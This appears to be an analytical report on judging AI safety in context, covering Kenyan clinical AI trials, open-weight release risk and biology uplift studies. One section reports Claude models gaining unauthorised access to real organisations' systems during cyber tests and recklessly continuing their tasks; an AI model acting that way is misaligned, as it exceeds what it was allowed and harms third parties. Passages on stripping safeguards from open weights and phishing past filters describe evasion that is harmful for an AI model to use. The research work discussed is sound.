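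Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda called them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' reports may also not be a good measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

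The error count also has weaknesses. The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which matters in a busy clinic.

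OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It funded the study, helped with the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who judged the records. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The physicians did not know which visits involved AI, which limits how far the company's role could have biased their ratings, but a more independent test was still needed.

A randomised trial of an almost identical tool at all 16 clinics began four days after the study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice during the tool's development but had no role in the trial. Two of the paper's authors held stock options in Penda.

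The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Some clinics had an uneven split of patients between the groups, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the estimate slightly favoured the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely and a small one is quite possible.

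The trial did confirm that clinicians kept better records and made better plans. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they would call the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for visits with the tool as for those without it. The same was true of the treatment plan.

Several things may explain why this did not produce a clear benefit for patients. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious. Clinicians often did not take the advice. The family physicians judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed only about 20% in full and another 57% in part. Clinicians in the earlier study had also learned to avoid some mistakes before a warning appeared, and some of them were presumably in the trial's control group.

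Deaths and hospital admissions would be a more convincing measure, but only 31 patients in the main analysis died or were admitted. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, a problem similar to Waymo's with road deaths. They say that which outcome suits a general-purpose technology in a field as broad as primary care is still an open question. Measures that cover every patient change too little to detect, but measuring a single disease misses most of what the tool does.

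### What a hospital, a regulator or a patient can conclude

| Study | Who used the AI | Comparator | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | Nobody (simulated cases) | Generalist physicians working alone | Correct diagnosis | Much better |
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public, in imagined scenarios | People using search engines or their own knowledge | Naming a relevant condition | Worse |
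| | | | Choosing what to do | No clear difference |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers with real patients | Colleagues without the tool | Errors in the record | Fewer |
| | | | Patients not feeling better | No clear difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers with real patients | Colleagues without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | No clear difference |

These results are compatible because the studies differed in their users, comparators or outcomes. GPT-4o could name a relevant condition when it had the whole case. Penda's clinicians gave it nearly the whole case because they had examined the patient and recorded what they found, and they were trained to judge its advice. Members of the public had to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. Errors in a clinic's records could also fall without a visible change in recovery, because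 most of these patients were going to recover anyway.

Microsoft's result gives a hospital good reason to run a trial, but it does not predict how the hospital's own doctors would perform with the system. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. A network of clinics similar to Penda's has more relevant evidence. It could reasonably expect better records and decisions if it also worked on getting clinicians to respond, but it should not promise that more patients will get well. GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, although these figures leave out staff time and the cost of building the software.

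A regulator can conclude that a high score on a medical exam is not enough evidence to approve a chatbot as a medical adviser for the public. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before deploying one. The regulator could also treat the Kenyan trial as evidence about AI Consult, with its instructions, warnings and trained users, but not about GPT-4o in a chat window. The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the clinics introduced it without its review.

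Bean and colleagues' experiment is the closest match to the situation of a patient at home. It suggests giving a chatbot a full description at the start and not treating its list of possible conditions as a diagnosis. It doesn't suggest that a search engine is a safe alternative, because participants with and without chatbots tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, and most chose the wrong course of action. A patient cannot infer much from the Nairobi results, because there a clinician read the AI's advice.

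### Too many kinds of user

Testing in context cannot cover every kind of user. If each of the 14 details in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 profiles. Asking a model 48 questions for each would produce 786,432 answers to evaluate, even without longer conversations or other subjects. The researchers accept that full coverage may be intractable. Trials with people are even slower. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released much better models.

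Testing a model alone is still useful as a cheap first filter. A model that misses a diagnosis when given the whole case is unlikely to find it from a partial description, so there is little point in recruiting 1,300 people to try it. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. In several of the scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The models may also rank differently when people use them. Command R+ was the weakest of the three alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

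Software can imitate some of the context at low cost, with mixed results. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their scores did not show which scenarios people would find hard. AI may be more useful for marking records. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same marking instructions as the physicians. Each model agreed with the physicians on errors in patients' histories slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, but the models found a larger fall in treatment errors (22% and 19%, against the physicians' 13%). This could be because AI Consult had led clinicians to write records that a language model would rate highly.

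A sensible compromise is to test every model alone, use AI-scored profiles to look for users who may be at particular risk, and run trials with people only for those users. Kempermann and colleagues would prioritize highly vulnerable people facing high-stakes decisions. That seems right if only a few groups can be tested, but it would leave out moderately vulnerable users, who probably number many more and whose health advice also scored lower.

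## Phishing emails and published model weights: is safety a property of the model?

The school and clinic results fit a general claim by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

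Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful web page or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, and colleagues send each other such messages every day. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer who wanted to be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email would have to stop it from writing any emails.

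Disinformation raises the same problem. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did.

They conclude that a model cannot reliably prevent misuse because it lacks the necessary information. A strict model will refuse many innocent requests, and a lenient one will help with harmful requests that look innocent. The main defences should therefore be where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

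The claim is narrower than the post's title. It is mainly about misuse, including non-malicious misuse, such as a pupil asking for help with an equation without mentioning that it is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they agree that it makes sense to study models alone when the concern is people relying on wrong medical or legal advice. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

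Narayanan and Kapoor originally made another exception for intimate images of people who had not consented. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone consented, so the only way to block these images is to refuse all intimate images. Many developers do that, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tradeoff worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a safeguard inside a model can be worth having even when the model lacks the context to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones, if the legitimate uses it blocks are not very valuable.

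### What belongs to the model and what belongs to its use

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product or deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor did not call safety training useless. They mostly differ over how often the model is the right place to intervene.

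*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to separate what depends on the model from what depends on its use. The use determines which risks are relevant. A false statement, for example, matters a great deal in a summary of a legal contract and much less in a summary of a film review. But the tendency to make false statements, which safety engineering would call a hazard, stays with the model across deployments, so a company that has measured it for one use need not start again for the next.

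A company that runs a model on its own computers can also guard against misuse by reviewing everything an account has asked for, which may be hundreds of requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, partly because a later attack can reveal what the earlier requests were for. In 2024 they had little evidence of how well such monitoring worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, including scams and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that monitoring catches some misuse, but not how much the company missed. Phishing may be especially hard to catch because the emails can also look innocuous to a company that monitors its model, as a reply to a reader on AI as Normal Technology points out.

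### Different models in the same setting

The Turkish school experiment used one model in two products, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put several models in one situation to investigate accidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

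Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had often described the real internet as part of the simulation. In its September assessment, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on tests in which it restarted Claude Mythos 5 at points in the original record and changed what the model encountered. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

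Anthropic then tested several models in a simulated version of the situation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Since the situation was the same, the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that a disposition can be a property of the model, and that developers can make one model safer than another in this respect.

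However, the disposition alone did not cause the harm. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The models were also running without the filters against cyberattacks that come with its public products, and the filters on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied in depth. In general:

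chance of harm = chance that the setting allows it × chance that the model acts harmfully in such a setting

Suppose, for illustration, that one test in 10,000 left such an opening. A model that acted harmfully in 80% of those tests would cause harm in 8 of every 100,000 tests, and one that did so in 30% would cause harm in 3. Closing the opening would bring both figures to zero. The model's disposition still matters because no company can be sure it has closed every opening.

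Testers can also give a model internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the testers did this and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

The percentages may not hold outside the simulation. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wide access for an independent investigation. There is also no good way to estimate from the incidents how often similar ones would occur in ordinary use. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, but in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no comparable opportunity.

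Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem was, because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows that a disposition may belong to the model and still go undetected until someone tests it in the right setting.

### When anyone can download the model

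The filters and monitoring described above depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer cannot see what those people ask the model or suspend their accounts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models have "no undo button", because hosting sites can delete a dangerous model but not the copies that people have already made.

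*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) describes which safeguards still work after a model's weights are published. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Anyone who has the weights can easily switch off a separate filter that screens requests and answers. Safety training remains in the model, but a small amount of further training on harmful examples can undo it. Ordinary users can also weaken it by accident when they train the model on harmless data.

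The most durable safeguard so far seems to be removing hazardous material from the training data, which leaves much less for an attacker to recover later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found this up to ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful capabilities. It is not a complete solution, because a user can supply the missing information along with the request.

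For the developer of an open-weight model, safety comes close to being a property of the model, because the model is the only thing the developer still controls. The argument about phishing still holds, since email scanners never depended on the developer. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes an open model from an open system, to which a company may add its own filters. That distinction matters for a company that wants to build a safe product, but filters offer no protection against somebody who deliberately leaves them out.

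Narayanan and Kapoor concluded instead that if safeguards inside a model do little to prevent misuse, publishing its weights may be about as safe as keeping them private. They thought researchers should compare the two separately for each kind of misuse.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted threat modelling from computer security into a method for estimating the marginal risk of open models, relative to closed models and older technology. They applied it to two examples, automated searches for software flaws and the making of sexual images of real people without consent.

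| Step | Finding software flaws | Intimate images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need to find only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
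| 3. Existing defences | Several layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own search tools | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread and runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can use models tailored to depict a specific person, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use AI too and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because nobody can withdraw the models, though action against tailored models and images is feasible |
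| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and better models will not greatly favour attackers | People will go on misusing existing models even if later ones have good safeguards |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The second and third steps establish the baseline, and the fourth assesses what open models add to it. The fifth step accounts for defences that do not exist yet but would be easy to build.

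Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, and found six of the studies incomplete. One of these showed that language models could help someone write spear phishing emails on a large scale (spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person). But it did not show that the emails would get past spam filters, or that open models were more dangerous in this respect than closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study cannot establish marginal risk by itself, but is not necessarily flawed.

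The findings in the table are now out of date, especially the one about software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open and closed models on cybersecurity tests. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The closed models have also become far more capable, as the incidents at Anthropic showed. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

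This undermines an assumption in the sixth step. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to keep better access to the best tools, and they still do if they can use a closed model several months before attackers can download its equal. But that lead is now only about four to seven months, during which defenders would have to find the flaws, repair them and persuade everyone to install the repairs. The 2024 estimate of "low" marginal risk is therefore no basis for a decision today. AISI's tests do not provide a new estimate, because they measure what models can do and not how well defences hold up.

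The finding on intimate images depends less on the newest models, because the models people were misusing in 2024 still exist, and improvements in later models cannot remove them from circulation.

Even an up-to-date assessment would cover only one kind of misuse of one kind of model. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in capability that evaluating them as one group makes little sense. It also warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, for much the same reason that Waymo's record cannot yet establish a death rate.

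### A baseline that moves

The most important objection to marginal risk concerns what counts as existing risk. Suppose that ten successive releases each raise the risk of some harm by 5%. No single release looks important, but each one starts from the level that the previous one left, so after ten releases the risk has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

A safety rule may fail to detect this. If the rule allows any release that adds less than 10% to the existing risk, it will approve all ten. If it measures the increase from the original level instead, it will block the second release, which would bring the total increase to 10.25%. *Marginal risk is BS*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers can also get around the first kind of rule by splitting a release that would add too much risk into two or three smaller ones.

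OpenAI's decision to publish its gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows how the comparison works in practice. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that the company classed as high risk for biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to publish. The argument was sensible, and it was partly absolute because it referred to a fixed level of capability as well as to other models. But once published, gpt-oss became one of the existing models to which developers could compare the next release.

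*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are particularly worried about open weights. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they call it a "slippery slope" to decide on each open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

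Competitors can also shift the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to the risk of the company's models relative to competitors' models. A company might weaken its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use the other model. OpenAI added that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

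Williams and colleagues raise several problems with this. Companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, let alone a rival's, and they may not know about all of the rival's safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of people exposed. If one chatbot already gives dangerous advice to people in mental distress, a second that does the same will reach more of them. One careless company could also prompt several others to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

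*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies also count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The paper also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, the 63% increase above means that the ten releases together add 0.63 expected deaths a year if the original risk was one death a year, but about 63,000 if it was 100,000.

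The example also assumes that defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, it would end up about 2% lower than it started. So repeated small increases do not prove that the total risk is growing, and someone has to measure it to find out.

A moving baseline is still right for some decisions. A developer wants to know what releasing a model will change, which may be little if similar models are already available. What other models could already do was also in dispute when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A government, however, needs a fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one could allow "risk creep". It regards the choice as an open question.

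Developers could at least state which comparison they are making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about this. It recommends that developers specify whether their baseline includes modern AI, and that they prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### How the November 2026 framework handles accumulation

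Tse and colleagues accept that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if every release looks acceptable. They still recommend comparing a new open model with existing tools and closed models, but add two checks that do not rely only on that comparison.

The first is a set of "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. If a model crosses one, the developer should suspend the release, even if the model is only a small step from the previous one. Developers should check for this by testing both the model as released and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after altering it. Models below the red lines fall into a green zone, where full publication is acceptable, or a yellow zone, where the developer should restrict or stage the release. For example, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model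 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

In the second check, developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. In this framework the threshold also depends on how much harm society can absorb. The same model might be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them, although published weights are available in both.

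This response to the objection is reasonable but incomplete. Tse and colleagues do not say how often the review should happen or how to measure the accumulated risk. Each developer reviews its own decisions, so nobody is responsible for adding up the risk from different companies' releases. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing models.

Part of the framework also has a moving baseline, the best closed models. A release that exceeds them requires the most intensive testing, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. As closed models improve, a new open model could be more dangerous than its predecessors and still qualify for the lighter measures. Only the red lines and the periodic review would prevent this, so much depends on where developers draw the lines and how seriously they take the review.

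### Benefits and the decision to publish

Kapoor and colleagues do not present the six steps as a complete method for deciding whether to publish a model. The steps cover only known kinds of misuse, and they provide no way to compare the added benefits with the added risk or to count what society loses if a developer keeps the weights private. In the weighted sum over all of a model's uses, marginal risk accounts for some of the harms and none of the benefits.

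Those benefits could be large. Some safety research requires access to the weights. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that wasn't designed for them. Open models may also increase competition. Tse and colleagues list similar benefits and advise developers to weigh the added benefit against the added risk, but they quantify neither. They expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

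Benefits and risks also need the same baseline. A developer could make almost any release look worthwhile by comparing its risks with those of the latest models, but its benefits with a world without open models.

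## Biology: from test scores to laboratory work to the chance of an outbreak

One of the most serious worries about general-purpose models is that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Researchers can't test this directly, so they use substitutes, from exam questions to laboratory work with low-risk materials. Most of their studies measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than with other resources. Those resources are usually just the internet, so uplift is one part of marginal risk.

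The effect of 2025 models seemed to shrink as studies came closer to real laboratory work. Only forecasts exist for the remaining step, from laboratory skill to the chance of an outbreak.

### Test questions and computer tasks

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti of METR. Such a test measures whether a model can answer questions written by experts. But a novice whose experiment has failed must first notice what went wrong and describe it, and Bean and colleagues found that people reporting medical symptoms often left out important details.

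Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether the models help novices. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments questions from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Participants who had several leading models as well as the internet were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

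*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the underlying scores as about 5% without models and 17% with them. (The ratio of those rounded figures is about 3.4, so the 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model.) Novices with models still got about five answers in six wrong. But the questions were hard, and on three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models did better than the experts. That comparison may be somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

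The study was also small. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. It is hard to know how well they represent novices in general. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills typically did one long computing task each.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, concludes that a model's capability does not determine risk by itself, because much depends on how people use it. Safeguards do not seem to have been much of an obstacle, since almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which can be used for harm or benefit.

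### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Making a virus also takes practical skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising by eye whether they are healthy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site that tested whether models help novices with this kind of work.

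The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without them, not the effect of a public product.

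Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these formed a core series that modelled the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate on its own. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and set a goal for each task, but gave instruction only in safety and the general use of AI models. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

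Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

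Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The success rate with models divided by the rate without them (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The group with models appeared to do somewhat better on individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without, and that difference was significant.

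Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without. The steps are not independent, because a group with more people at one step will usually have more at the next, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. It does suggest that models helped people get started, which could matter for someone with more than eight weeks.

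### What an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 rules out

The main result does not rule out that models help. If we take 6.6% as the success rate for novices with only the internet, the interval corresponds to a rate between about 1.6% and 17% with models. The models could have made success much less likely, made no difference or more than doubled the chance. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

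The result does make a very large effect unlikely. If these models had made novices five times as likely to complete the sequence in eight weeks, we would expect about 25 successes in the group that had them, not four.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

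The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which would mean about two more successes for every hundred novices.

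A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, but not a firm finding. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. The estimate of 1.42 also applies to a single task, while making a virus would require completing all the tasks.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text.

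Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, later analysed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models, and found another reason for the low success rates. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported the findings on November 6 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The researchers looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose suitable materials and a method before doing any practical work. A model should be able to help with those choices, because they involve only information.

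Lack of laboratory skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

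The models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Still, the DNA task is the only one at which the group with models did worse, and it may be where newer models would help most.

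### Other studies since May 2026

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied written plans for attacks with several kinds of weapon. Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. The pre-release model tested gave no material uplift in biology over an internet search. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans, so the model may still have had a smaller effect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts who graded them could only estimate whether they would work.

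This result is compatible with the large effect that Zhang and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A model can greatly improve someone's answers to separate questions without making a whole plan much more likely to succeed.

The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right for the studies so far. Gupta and colleagues tested only written plans, so the best laboratory evidence still concerns models released by August 2025.

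### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

Even with a precise estimate of uplift, we would not know how much more likely an outbreak had become. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to link uplift to the chance of an outbreak. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before Active Site's results were known, and surveyed 65 of them again afterwards.

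Most forecasters expected novices to do better than they did. The median forecast for the core sequence was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. The trial's results clearly contradict the 27% forecast, but they are less decisive about how much models help, because the ratio of the two median forecasts (2.25) lies within the trial's interval.

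The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Both attacks and accidents, such as laboratory leaks, counted. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

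The institute then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast for the chance of an outbreak was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% with no uplift. A fivefold uplift therefore corresponded to slightly more than double the forecast risk.

The many other obstacles an attacker would face are not enough to explain the difference. If the chance of an outbreak were the chances of each step multiplied together, making one step five times as likely would make the outbreak five times as likely, however hard the other steps were.

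A better explanation is that many of the outbreaks in the forecast would not involve novices. A professional laboratory could have an accident, or trained scientists could carry out an attack. Suppose that novices account for a share *s* of the risk, and that only this share grows fivefold:

new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − s) + 5s = 1 + 4s

A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% is a factor of about 2.33, which makes *s* one third. The median forecasts therefore look as if a third of the risk depended on novices' success in the laboratory. If half of the novices with models succeeded, a tenfold uplift, the formula with the same *s* would give a risk of 1.2%, close to the median forecast of 1.3%.

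Parry and colleagues do not say that anyone reasoned this way, and the numbers could have other explanations. People who need a model to get through the laboratory tasks may be more likely to fail at the later steps. Forecasters may also have expected defences to improve, or doubted that success with supplied equipment would carry over to a real attempt.

The forecasts are not entirely consistent either. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. Yet for a hypothetical success rate of 25%, the median risk was 0.7%. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's beliefs, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat "fivefold uplift, double the risk" as a rule for converting uplift into risk.

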